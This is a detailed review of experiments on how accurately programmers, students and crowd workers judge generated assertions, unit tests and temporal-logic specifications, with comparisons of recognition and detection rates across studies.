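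Programmers judged assertions less accurately with under-specified comments than with exact ones (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). They were right 54.3 percent of the time with under-specified comments and 62.7 percent without any comment, although the researchers call this second comparison anecdotal. Yet they were more confident with under-specified comments than without a comment (4.25 against 3.99, p = 0.005). A partial explanation seems to make readers feel they have understood the assertion, and may lead them to skip what it leaves out.

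The loss of accuracy is the weaker of these two results. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and four kinds of comment can be paired in six ways. The accuracy result (p = 0.037) would not remain significant after a standard correction for even two comparisons, whereas the confidence result would remain significant after a correction for six. The rise in confidence is small, though, at a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 5. Exact comments showed no benefit, but each condition had only about 140 answers, so a gain of a few points could have gone undetected.

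Other research on comments gives similarly modest results. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Commenting source code* (2021) summarises an experiment in which 277 programmers fixed and extended existing code. Comments made no significant difference to correctness, which depended mainly on the task. *The effect of comments on program comprehension* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as still debated.

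The main worry about explanations that accompany an AI system's output is that they persuade people regardless of merit. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right, and *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) says that even incorrect explanations increase reliance. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), an online experiment with 34 participants, software engineers trusted an AI code reviewer more when its explanations were fuller, but followed its recommendations most often when the explanations were moderate. The experiment did not vary whether the recommendations were right, so it cannot show whether the added trust was deserved.

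*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a contrary result on confidence. In an experiment with about 200 people, explanations had no effect on how confident people were in decisions they made with an AI system's advice. Those people were also slightly more confident when the advice was correct than when it was incorrect, whereas Kaufman and Murali's programmers were not. Neither result necessarily applies to the other task, because deciding whether to take advice is different from checking a line of logic.

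Omissions from an explanation may matter more than whether there is one. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that developers overtrusted generated code when the requirements left constraints and invariants implicit. When developers spelled out constraints, invariants, forbidden behaviour and edge cases, they were less overconfident and judged the code more cautiously, even though the code was better. This fits the finding on under-specified comments, since in both cases people were more inclined to trust a result when the text did not mention the part that could be wrong. The added caution may be a drawback if it leads people to reject good code.

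### Features of the assertion and of the reader

The gap between recognition and detection surprised the researchers, so they looked for properties of the postconditions that might explain it. Incorrect postconditions had a slightly higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a piece of logic (4.85 on average, against 4.28 for correct ones). But this did not account for the difference in accuracy, and two other measures of complexity did not differ between correct and incorrect postconditions.

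An example from Endres and colleagues suggests why wrong assertions tend to be more complicated. The function `fix_spaces` replaces spaces in a text with underscores, and longer runs of spaces with a hyphen. GPT-4 tried to capture all of this behaviour in a postcondition and got it wrong. When the researchers asked for only one aspect, it wrote an assertion that the result contains no spaces, which is correct but would miss many bugs. Selecting assertions for correctness therefore tends to favour weaker ones.

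Some forms of assertion were easier to judge than others. The odds of a right answer were about twice as high for postconditions that check a value's type or state an arithmetic equality. They were about a third lower for implications (if this, then that) and for statements about every element of a list, but both results were only borderline significant (p = 0.05 and p = 0.07). The tests treat every answer as independent, although the same people and assertions appear many times in the data. There were only 52 postconditions, so two or three easy functions could make a whole form look easy.

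Kaufman and Murali also compared people's ratings of completeness with a measure that Endres and colleagues had devised. To compute it, Endres and colleagues had a language model write many solutions to the same problem and kept the faulty ones that differed from the working solution, and from each other, on at least one test. The score of a correct postcondition is the share of these faulty programs that it exposes:

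score = (faulty programs that violate the postcondition on some test) / (all faulty programs)

An assertion that is always true exposes none of them and scores 0, and one that allows only the correct output scores 1. People's ratings rose with this score, and Kaufman and Murali conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. The correlation was only 0.18, however, where 1 is perfect agreement. With hundreds of ratings, that is statistically significant, but a reviewer's opinion of how much an assertion covers would be a poor substitute for computing the score. People also rated correct postconditions as somewhat more complete than incorrect ones (2.66 against 2.35), so they seem to have sensed some difference in quality even when they missed the error.

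The researchers found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. Staats and colleagues had found the same with students, but had too few of them to rule out a moderate effect. This study had almost three times as many people and a wider range of experience, but it included few veterans, and eight or nine answers gave only a rough score for each person. Its results make a strong benefit from ordinary experience unlikely, but provide little evidence about people who write specifications for a living.

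### Ten programmers thinking aloud

To see how people reached their verdicts, the researchers recruited ten more programmers and asked them to think aloud while judging postconditions for the five functions in the table above. The ten made 50 judgements in total. Seven were professionals and three were students. Nine had programmed for more than five years, but only one had much experience of writing assertions.

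In 31 of the 50, the programmer read the English first, formed an expectation and then confirmed it against the code. In 7 they started from the code, in 10 they went back and forth, and in the other 2 they said too little to tell. The researchers identified five strategies in the transcripts for deciding whether a postcondition was correct, and many programmers used several on the same item.

*Clause comparison* means matching each condition in the function with a condition in the postcondition. It worked well for `any_int`, where the docstring lists separate requirements. One participant noticed that the incorrect postcondition never required the numbers to be integers, and another checked all three conditions in the correct one. In the survey, five of the ten postconditions were each judged correctly by at least 75 percent of people. For four of those five, every think-aloud participant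 who saw the postcondition compared clauses at least once.

In a *logic walk-through*, the participant follows the data through the postcondition and asks whether the result is what the function should return. One participant summarized an assertion as requiring the largest value in the valid range if x is at most y, and −1 otherwise, and thought it seemed correct. The summary matches `choose_num` but does not cover a range that contains no even number.

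A *positive example* is an input for which the function's result satisfies the postcondition, and a *negative example*, or counterexample, is one for which it does not. One participant chose 3 for both x and y. There is no even number between 3 and 3, so the function returns −1, and the participant pointed out that the assertion would fail.

The last strategy is *intuition*, a sense that the postcondition looks right or wrong without any systematic check.

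Participants rarely used counterexamples to search for errors. They judged a postcondition incorrect 29 times and gave a negative example in 18 of those cases. In 14 of the 18, they already suspected an error from comparing clauses, walking through the logic or intuition, and used the example to confirm it. Participants who thought a postcondition was right only occasionally tried to break it. One said that the correct assertion for `match_parens` seemed right, then looked for a case that would refute it. People who look for a counterexample only after they suspect an error will miss errors that raise no suspicion, such as those in the postconditions of StackAr's `top`.

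Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 judgements and got 7 of them wrong, compared with 4 wrong among the other 38. Only 3 judgements rested on intuition alone. Intuition may not have caused the errors, since people probably fall back on it when an assertion is hard and their other strategies have failed. The researchers found no clear relationship between the number of strategies someone used and whether the answer was right.

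The ten did better than the survey participants, judging correctly in 39 of 50 cases, or 78 percent, compared with an average of about 58 percent in the survey for the same ten postconditions. They also rejected more of what they saw, 58 percent compared with about 41 percent. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the mix of correct and incorrect versions may have differed. But having to explain a verdict to a researcher may have made people check more carefully. If so, the low detection rate in the survey partly reflects how much effort people chose to make, as well as their ability.

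### How far the results carry

The researchers preregistered only their predictions about comments. They had not predicted the gap between recognition and detection, and they describe the analyses that followed from it as exploratory. The gap is unlikely to be a fluke found among many comparisons, as unplanned findings often are, because it is large, appears in a simple comparison of all the answers, and matches the one from 2012. The findings about implications and type checks have no such support.

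All the functions were short and self-contained, and a single assertion could capture most of what each one did. Kaufman and Murali expect larger programs to make the problem worse. That seems likely for code spread over many functions, where a reviewer can't see everything that affects the result, but their experiment did not test it. The participants were all in the United States, and either worked for software companies or came through universities.

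The researchers made half the postconditions wrong so that they would have enough answers of both kinds. A good tool would propose a smaller share of wrong ones. Endres and colleagues obtained a correct postcondition from GPT-4 for up to 96 percent of the problems in their benchmark, though they counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Reviewers who rarely see an error might stop looking for one, which would lower the detection rate in practice below 49 percent. But a programmer who is going to rely on the assertion at work has more reason to check it than a volunteer who receives a gift card.

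The models were old by the time the preprint appeared. Kaufman and Murali name GPT-3.5-turbo as the source of both the assertions and the comments, and the set they drew on also contains output from GPT-4. They argue that the results should carry over to newer models because they studied human understanding, not the models' ability. This is only partly convincing, because newer models would make different mistakes, and how often people catch a mistake depends on the mistake. Participants caught 75 percent of the errors in `any_int` and 10 percent of those in `common`.

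No experiment seems to have repeated the test with assertions from 2026 models, but *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gives some evidence of what those assertions are like. The study gave models, including GPT-5.5, English requirements and faulty programs and asked for formal specifications. Stronger models wrote more valid specifications that exposed the faulty program. They also wrote more complex specifications that the researchers could not classify, including about 42 percent of GPT-5.5's valid ones. When the verifier accepted a faulty program, it was usually because the model had followed the program's behaviour instead of the requirement. Clause comparison, the strategy that worked best for the think-aloud participants, could easily miss such an error because the specification would match the code.

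## Judging generated tests when the code may be wrong

Participants in the invariant experiments could take the code as correct, but a programmer who uses a test generator cannot. These tools pick inputs for a function, run the function on them, and write tests that expect whatever it returned. If the function has a bug, a test may expect the buggy result. The reviewer must therefore judge whether the result matches what the function was intended to do, which cannot be determined from the code alone. Barr, Harman and colleagues call this the test oracle problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* and note that, without automation, a person has to make the judgement.

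Honfi and Micskei (2021), in *Classifying generated white-box tests*, a talk on their experiments, give an example. A function should add up a given number of array elements, starting from a given position. In Python, and without its check on the inputs, it looks like this:

```
def calculate_sum(start, number, a):
    total = 0
    for i in range(start, start + number - 1):
        total += a[i]
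    return total
```

A generator might produce these two tests:

```
assert calculate_sum(0, 0, [4, 5, 6, 7, 8]) == 0
assert calculate_sum(0, 4, [4, 5, 6, 7, 8]) == 15
```

The first test is right, since the sum of no elements is 0. The second is wrong, because the first four elements add up to 22 but the loop stops one element early. Both tests pass because their expected values came from the function. A reviewer who accepts the second test records the bug as expected behaviour. If someone later corrects the loop, the test will fail and make the correction look like a mistake.

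### Students judging IntelliTest's output

David Honfi and Zoltán Micskei measured how well people make this judgement. *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (Honfi, 2017) reports on the first two sessions, with 54 students. *Classifying generated white-box tests* (Honfi and Micskei, 2019) adds a replication that brings the total to 106. "White-box" means that the generator works from the program's code. All the participants were graduate students in a software verification course, where they had already used the generator, Microsoft's IntelliTest.

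Each session used one open-source C# project. The first two sessions used NBitcoin, a Bitcoin library (30 students), and Math.NET Numerics, a mathematics library (24 students). The replication used NodaTime (22 students) and NetTopologySuite (30 students).

The researchers planted artificial faults, choosing the types from a survey of programmers' most common faults. In NBitcoin, for example, they changed a method that tests whether two amounts are equal so that it always returned true. They changed another method to compare the lengths of two identifiers instead of two quantities. In Math.NET, they removed one condition from an input check. They then ran IntelliTest on the faulty code and picked three very different tests for each of five methods. The averages in the preprint are consistent with three tests that recorded a fault and twelve correct tests in each of the first two projects.

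For each of the 15 tests, a web page showed the test's code and the method's documentation comment, and the student marked the test as OK or wrong. Students also had the whole project open in a development environment, where they could run and debug the tests but not change the code. After a tutorial with examples of both kinds of test, they had about an hour.

### How often the students were right

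The median misclassification rate across all 106 students was 20 percent, or three of 15 tests. The talk gives a range of 14 to 33 percent around that median.

In the preprint, students detected on average 77 percent of the fault-recording tests in NBitcoin and 60 percent in Math.NET. They recognised 80 percent of the correct tests in NBitcoin and 77 percent in Math.NET. Only 2 of the 54 students judged all 15 tests correctly, and every test was misjudged by at least one student. Overall, the students were right 79 percent of the time for NBitcoin and 74 percent for Math.NET. A student who accepted all 15 tests without reading them would have scored 80 percent but found none of the faults.

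The difference in detection between the projects was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). One possible reason is that the faults in NBitcoin were in the class under test, whereas those in Math.NET were in other classes that the class under test called, so students had to look further to find the cause. The projects differed in many other ways, so this is a guess.

Honfi describes the tests that caused the most trouble, and in each the documentation left something for the reader to work out:

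- An NBitcoin test expected an exception, an error that the code raises deliberately. This was the right behaviour, but only the documentation of another method implied it. More students got this test wrong than right.
- A Math.NET test asked for a result that depended on the factorial of 171, which is too large for the number format. The library correctly returned infinity. The documentation said that such numbers "overflow", and students probably expected an exception.
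- Another Math.NET test recorded a fault in the check that rules out impossible inputs when counting combinations. The documentation did not mention the check, although it follows from the definition.

Exceptions generally make generated tests harder to judge. Honfi and Micskei explain that a reviewer has to consider whether the input should raise an exception, whether it triggers a fault, and whether the code did raise an exception. Six of the eight combinations of answers can occur, and the test is right in two of them and wrong in four. Whether the test passes helps little, because the tools follow different conventions. IntelliTest writes a passing test for an exception thrown inside the class it is testing, while another generator, EvoSuite, does so for every exception it detects.

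Experience did not clearly help. Years of programming made no significant difference to either rate. Students with one to two years of work experience recognised 73 percent of the correct tests, significantly fewer than the 84 percent for those with under six months. Perhaps the more experienced students were more suspicious, but the researchers compared these groups only because they were the two largest, and nobody had predicted the result.

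### What the screen recordings showed

The researchers recorded every student's screen and spent 66 hours labelling events in the videos of the first two sessions. Most students ran the tests, and many stepped through the code with a debugger. A reviewer who runs a generated test learns what the code does, but the test already contains that information. So students had to get the intended result from the documentation or their own knowledge. They spent most of their time on the test and the method's comment.

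In NBitcoin, participants spent almost as long reading the class itself. In Math.NET, they read the class much less, probably because they already knew combinatorics. This familiarity did not improve detection, though they may have needed to look at the called classes instead.

A judgement took about two minutes on average, but times in the preprint ranged from under 2 seconds to nearly 14 minutes. Students usually spent longest on the first test of a method and sped up as they went on. Some spent only seconds on the last few tests. They may have understood the code by then or been tired, but the recordings don't show which.

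In the exit survey, most students said they had enough time, but many were not confident in their answers. Students mentioned difficulty judging tests of cases that the documentation did not cover, such as a comparison with `null`. The researchers suggest that generators should write "observed" instead of "assert", so that a test does not look like a claim about correct behaviour, but they did not test whether this helps.

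### Crowd workers judging assertions against documentation

The students in Budapest could see the code, which may have biased them towards its actual behaviour. In the CrowdOracles experiment, Pastore and colleagues gave people the documentation instead. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, saw a short Java test generated by EvoSuite and could click on a method's name to read its description. For each assertion, they chose one of four answers: it is correct, the documentation is not enough to tell, it is wrong and should be removed, or it is wrong and should be replaced with one they supplied.

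Most of the tests were for Java's standard `Stack` class, which has clear documentation. The researchers planted faults in the class and had EvoSuite generate tests from the faulty versions. They selected 21 tests containing 50 assertions, 23 of them wrong. A typical wrong assertion required a new stack to be non-empty. Four more tests, with seven assertions, were "hard cases" based on real bugs in two Java libraries, which had more complicated classes and less helpful documentation.

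The results depended first on who did the work. When anyone could take part, 62 percent of answers were wrong, and workers rejected only 20 percent of the wrong assertions. The researchers then required workers to pass a short exam in which they judged and corrected three small tests. After that, 90 percent of the qualified workers' answers about `Stack` were right. They detected about 87 percent of the wrong assertions and recognised about 92 percent of the correct ones. These two rates are approximate because the published counts of judgements do not quite match the number of assertions of each kind.

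On the hard cases, 69 percent of answers were right. Workers detected 78 percent of the wrong assertions but rejected 38 percent of the correct ones. If an answer counts as right only when the worker chose the expected option, they accepted only 46 percent of the correct assertions. One test created a table with an initial capacity of 174 and asserted that the capacity was 3. That was correct for this library, but the library's documentation led workers to expect 174. Another assertion could not be decided from the documentation, and only 35 percent of answers said so. Pastore and colleagues conclude that poor documentation strongly degrades performance. With only seven assertions, the exact rates mean little, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

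The researchers also let workers vote. For `Stack`, they accepted an answer if at least 60 percent of five workers agreed on it. This gave the right decision for 93 percent of assertions and the wrong one for 4 percent, and left the rest undecided. With 15 workers and a 70 percent threshold, no decisions were wrong, but 18 percent of assertions stayed undecided.

Voting helped much less with the hard cases. With 20 workers and a threshold of 60 percent, 29 percent of decisions were wrong. Raising the threshold to 90 percent halved that figure but left 71 percent undecided. Voting cancels out mistakes that people make independently, so it is little use when a misleading description leads most readers to the same mistake.

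Crowd workers cost only 15 to 20 cents for each completed test, but collecting five answers per test from qualified workers took a median of 4 days, and collecting ten took a median of 17 days.

### Wrong assertions left in EvoSuite's tests

Two experiments came closer to how developers use test generators at work, where they aren't given a list of assertions to mark. In *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?*, Fraser, Staats and colleagues (2015) asked 97 people, nearly all students, to test Java classes with five planted faults each, and gave them an hour per class. Some wrote their tests by hand, and others started from tests that EvoSuite had generated from the faulty class. Those with generated tests were told to edit them so that any test that revealed a fault would fail, and to delete tests they did not understand.

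The generated tests exercised much more of the code, but the people who had them found no more faults. The first experiment, with 49 people, suggests that many wrong assertions went unnoticed. The researchers ran each person's final tests on the correct version of the class, where a failing test expects something the class should not do.

For `Option`, a class that handles command-line options, people using EvoSuite had an average of 8.5 such tests out of 47, and none of them had fewer than 3. People who wrote their tests by hand had 1.2. The EvoSuite users found an average of 0.4 of the five faults and the hand-writers found 0.9, a difference that could be due to chance. For `Rational`, a class for fractions, the EvoSuite users had 5.1 bad tests and the hand-writers had 2.8, but this difference was not significant either. A third class also had more bad tests with EvoSuite, but a setup problem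 affected it.

These figures do not give a detection rate, because the researchers did not report how many wrong assertions people saw and then corrected. Some bad tests may also come from people's own edits. With 47 tests and an hour, participants had little more than a minute for each test, so some may never have read the wrong assertions. Fraser and colleagues found that people seemed to spend most of their time analysing what the tool had produced. Participants could also misread an assertion. In a quiz beforehand on whether each of five assertions would hold, they were right 79 percent of the time.

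### Are tests easier to judge than invariants?

The table compares the average rates from the experiments that measured both kinds of error.

| What people judged | Recognition rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Daikon's invariants (30 students, 2012) | 74% | 54% |
| Assertions from a language model (86 programmers, 2026) | 74% | 49% |
| IntelliTest's tests for NBitcoin (30 students) | 80% | 77% |
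| IntelliTest's tests for Math.NET (24 students) | 77% | 60% |
| EvoSuite's assertions for `Stack` (qualified crowd workers) | 92% | 87% |
| EvoSuite's assertions, hard cases (qualified crowd workers) | 62% | 78% |

People were better at detecting wrong tests than wrong invariants. They were not consistently better at recognising correct tests, and they did worst on the cases that the crowd found hard.

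None of these experiments asked people to judge the same behaviour both as a general statement and as a concrete test, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is that a test supplies the input, whereas a reader can reject a false invariant only by thinking of a case that breaks it. For example, a reader can reject the second test of `calculate_sum` by adding four numbers and comparing the answer with 15. The crowd workers seem to have managed this kind of calculation. When they identified a wrong assertion and wrote a replacement, the replacement was right 87 percent of the time for `Stack` and 95 percent for the hard cases.

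But the experiments differed in other ways that could also explain the gap. The students who judged Daikon's invariants worked on paper and had less than half a minute for each, whereas the students in Budapest had a debugger and took about two minutes. Time alone does not explain the gap, because the programmers who judged a language model's assertions also took about two minutes and detected the fewest errors. The mistakes were different too. Many planted faults produce plainly absurd results, such as a new stack that is not empty, while a false invariant that held in hundreds of test runs is usually nearly true.

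A concrete case also doesn't show whether the behavior is intended. Suppose a generator pushed `null` onto StackAr's stack and wrote a test expecting `top` to return `null`. The reviewer would immediately see the case that most students in 2012 overlooked, but would still have to decide whether the class should allow it. The students in Budapest found this sort of test hard to judge.

Accepting a test also establishes much less than accepting an invariant, because a test covers only one input. A reviewer could judge both tests of `calculate_sum` correctly and find the bug, but only because the generator happened to include the second one. Given only the first test, the reviewer would be right to accept it, and the bug would remain.

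## Checking temporal-logic specifications of robot behaviour

Unlike a single test, a robot specification covers every path the robot might take, so whoever approves it has to judge all of them at once. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory have twice measured how well people do this, giving participants a map and a formula but no code.

### Signal temporal logic

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a notation for describing how quantities such as position or speed change over time. It has "and", "or" and "not", plus operators that carry a time interval. G[0,10] ("globally", or "always") in front of a condition means that the condition holds at every moment from 0 to 10. F[0,10] ("finally", or "eventually") means that it holds at one or more moments in that interval.

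Suppose a robot moves around a grid one square at a time. It wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one square of a guard, who stands still. Here is a specification for it, invented for illustration:

```
G[0,30] (distance_to_guard > 1)  and  F[0,30] (at_goal)
```

The formula means that the robot is more than one square from the guard at every step from 0 to 30 and at the goal at some step in that range, and every path that satisfies it wins.

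If the first interval is changed to [0,20], many paths that satisfy the formula still win, but the robot could keep clear of the guard for 20 steps, pass right beside it at step 25 and reach the goal at step 28. That path satisfies the formula but loses. Planning software may choose any path the formula allows, so one losing path makes the specification *invalid*. Whether such a path exists depends on the map, because the guard may be too far away to reach.

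### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Many robotics researchers recommend temporal logic partly because people can supposedly read it. For *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann searched a research database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable". They found 25 that claimed people could interpret the specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, but none built that research into its method, and none had anyone but its own authors interpret a specification. The search used one database and one query, so it may have missed an exception, but the papers it found offered little evidence for the claim.

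The researchers then ran the experiment themselves. Most of the 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and the rest from research groups in formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with specification and proof. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods, meaning at least 4 on a 5-point scale. Participants rated themselves, but the researchers lowered a rating when the person's explanation showed a misunderstanding, such as mistaking everyday arithmetic for formal logic.

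After instruction and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. A case consisted of a starting map for a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to avoid the red agents, which never moved, reach a flag and bring it home. Participants chose one of three answers:

- the specification is valid, because blue wins under every plan that meets it
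- it is invalid, because no plan can meet it
- it is invalid, because blue can lose under a plan that meets it

Participants also rated their confidence. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols. Each participant saw some as raw formulas, some in English with one condition per line and nested conditions indented, and some as decision trees. Participants earned $5 plus 67 cents for every right answer, and the best scorer got another $25.

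On average, participants were right 45 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33 percent. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 percent.

Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse held for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large, at 0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Similarly, the programmers who thought aloud while judging assertions mostly constructed a counterexample only after something had made them suspicious.

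The format of the specification made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants liked the English version best but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been their main difficulty. Complexity made no significant difference either, though there was a slight trend towards more errors on longer and more deeply nested specifications. All the specifications were short compared with what a working robot would need.

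Participants familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28), but their scores varied considerably. Confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Across all participants, it was only 0.09 standard deviations higher for right answers, a detectable difference but too small to act on. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident throughout, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Thirteen people are too few to establish how experts behave, but if they are typical, a team would gain little by asking its most confident reviewer.

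### Making people draw the paths

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them look for a losing one might help. Siu's group tried this the following year in a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), which borrowed *active learning* from education research, the idea that students learn more by doing something with the material than by only reading it.

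The 55 participants, again mostly from the volunteer pool, each judged ten specifications for a simpler game, close to the grid example above. This time they could answer only "valid" or "invalid". A control group just answered. People in the other two groups first had to draw paths on the map that met the specification, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, software checked each path and rejected any that broke the specification. People in that group could give up on a question after three failed attempts, and the researchers then counted the answer as wrong.

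| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths doubled the time and made no significant difference to accuracy. With about 15 people per group and such varied scores, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten points, so it rules out only a large benefit. The overall accuracy of 65 percent is not an improvement on the 45 percent of 2023, because guessing between two answers already gives 50 percent.

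In the group without feedback, 34 percent of the paths people drew broke the specification, although the instructions asked only for paths that met it. On invalid specifications, people who wrongly answered "valid" were more likely to have drawn paths that met the specification than people who correctly answered "invalid". So some people reached the correct answer by relying on a losing path that the specification forbade, but such a path does not show that the specification is invalid.

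The group with feedback could not make that mistake, and its members seldom gave up (8 of 160 questions). But people who thought a specification was valid only had to find three winning paths, and an invalid specification usually allows many. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing may have focused people on a small part of what the specification allowed. One participant described a more promising approach, which was to imagine a robot trying to get caught and check whether the specification would stop it.

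Unlike in 2023, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. This weakens the case that people lean towards approval in such tasks, though this smaller study would have had trouble detecting a moderate lean. The result on confidence held up, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers in any of the three groups. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and the link was stronger for wrong answers than for right ones.

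### Misreading linear temporal logic

Neither robot experiment can show whether people misunderstood a formula or understood it and missed a losing path. Studies of an older notation, linear temporal logic (LTL), distinguish these two errors. LTL describes a sequence of states, such as which lights on a panel are on at each step. Its operators are "always", "eventually", "in the next state" and "until", and it has no clock times.

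Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's short introduction to linear temporal logic (LTL). Over two years, they tested students in a logic course at a US university and 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL before. Participants described formulas in English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and decided whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula.

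Three misreadings came up repeatedly:

- `Red until Green` requires that green comes on at some point. Half of the 57 students in one round, and 9 of the 11 in another, described it in a way that let red stay on forever.
- `Red => next(next(next(Red)))` concerns only the first state: if red is on now, it is on three steps later. Many readers took it as a rule for all times, as though it began with "always".
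- `eventually(Red and next(always(not Red)))` looks like a way to write that red is on exactly once. But red can flash on and off any number of times first, because "eventually" may refer to the last flash instead of the first.

Four of the researchers' answers contained the last error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. A correct version is `(not Red) until (Red and next(always(not Red)))`. Someone who would write the faulty formula would presumably also approve it if a tool proposed it, because the same misunderstanding would keep them from noticing the error.

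Deciding whether one sequence satisfies a formula was the easiest of the three tasks, as one would expect, because the case to check is given. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found a faint version of the asymmetry in their own results. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones except for the formula-violating sequences in one round.

### What training fixes

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports five more surveys that the same group ran later. Some covered LTLf, a version of the logic for sequences that end. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies. The questions differed between surveys, so small differences between rows mean little.

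| Who answered | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 31 students, before any lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students in the same course, after one lecture | 39% | 63% |
| 57 students, after four lectures, a lab and two assignments | 23% | 47% |
| 22 students in a course that relies on LTLf | 16% | 21% |
| 29 researchers with some exposure to LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 24 people, mostly attendees of a research symposium on LTLf | 20% | 34% |

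Error rates fall as teaching increases, then level off well above zero. The researchers at the symposium did no better than the students taking a full course on the subject. The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, who had 15 minutes to answer during the session, while the students did the survey as homework. But the researchers were specialists, and the formulas were one line long.

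Some misunderstandings seem to go away with teaching. Beginners often thought that "in the next state, red" covers the current state too, so that three nested "nexts" mean three red lights in a row. This accounted for 17 errors before the lecture and 6 after it, although the second survey had more questions that could reveal it. The misunderstanding was almost absent from the later rounds of the 2022 study. The "exactly once" error is more persistent, and four people in the symposium survey made it.

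Older experiments on Z, a notation for specifying software with sets and logic, show a similar pattern. In the 1990s, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, tested 120 people who knew Z, most of whom had also studied logic. One question gave two premises about a reactor: if the cooler's temperature is above the maximum, the status is not OK; and the status is not OK. Nothing follows about the temperature, since something else may have gone wrong. Yet on the hardest questions of this form, up to 45 percent of people drew a conclusion.

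Most of the students who judged StackAr's invariants made what looks like the same mistake when they took a `null` result from `top` to mean the stack is empty.

Vinter and colleagues found that expertise predicted accuracy better than anything else they measured. Their statistical model adds contributions from the person's expertise, the type of inference and the subject matter to get z, and the chance of a right answer is e^z / (1 + e^z). For a question like the one about the reactor, z is 0.60 for a novice and 2.38 for an expert, which gives 65 and 92 percent. People who called themselves proficient did about as well as those who called themselves experts, so nearly all of the gain came between novice and proficient. Training may not explain all of the gain, because people who reason well may be more likely to keep using the Z notation.

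In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) tested 25 students towards the end of a course on Z. The students correctly answered 89 percent of the questions about symbols and 79 percent of those about implications, but only 66 percent when one implication contained another. They did worst, at 63 percent, on incomplete operations, whose specifications leave some situations uncovered.

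Across these experiments, people learn what the symbols mean fairly quickly but still have trouble noticing the cases a formula leaves open, perhaps because few courses teach this skill. Siu and colleagues point out that training in formal methods includes little practice in checking specifications by hand, and they suggest borrowing from the training of auditors and lawyers, who look for ways around rules. Nobody in these experiments received such training, so whether it would help is unknown.

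### What carries over to programmers

In the robot experiments, the participants at MIT had to decide whether every behaviour that satisfies a specification is acceptable. A programmer judging an inferred invariant instead has to decide whether every execution of the program satisfies the invariant.

A statement can easily be true of a program and still be too weak to rule out incorrect programs. For example, a program that always returned an empty string would satisfy the postcondition for `fix_spaces` that the result contains no spaces. The results on robots are therefore evidence about whether people notice that a specification is too weak, which matters when someone will build or accept a program because it meets the specification. They are weaker evidence about whether people notice that an invariant is false.

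The 45 percent figure shouldn't be applied to programmers. Most of the participants were members of the public who had learned the notation minutes earlier, and they had to predict movements on a map, which is not much like reading code. The programmers who judged a language model's assertions did better, although they too recognised correct items far more often than they detected incorrect ones. Participants in the robot study did have one advantage, since the researchers told them exactly what counted as winning, whereas a programmer often has to work out the intent from a docstring.

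The LTL studies are closer to programming, because most participants were computing students reading one-line formulas. Some of their errors could not occur with Python assertions, which have no "until". But assertions can contain implications and statements about every element of a list, and readers of these must also work out which cases a condition covers. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study seemed to find these forms of assertion hardest.

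## Studies with more favourable results

When asked to classify invariants, people missed about half of the incorrect ones. In other studies with more favourable results, programmers said that wrong invariants were easy to remove, developers picked out useful ones for their own projects, and people rated specifications written by language models highly. These results do not contradict the error rates, because none of these studies counted how many wrong invariants people missed when relying only on their own judgement.

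### Annotating classes with a static checker

Before 2012, the impression that people easily spot wrong invariants came from *Invariant Inference for Static Checking* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2001). Nimmer and Ernst asked experienced programmers to annotate small Java classes until the static checker ESC/Java gave no more warnings.

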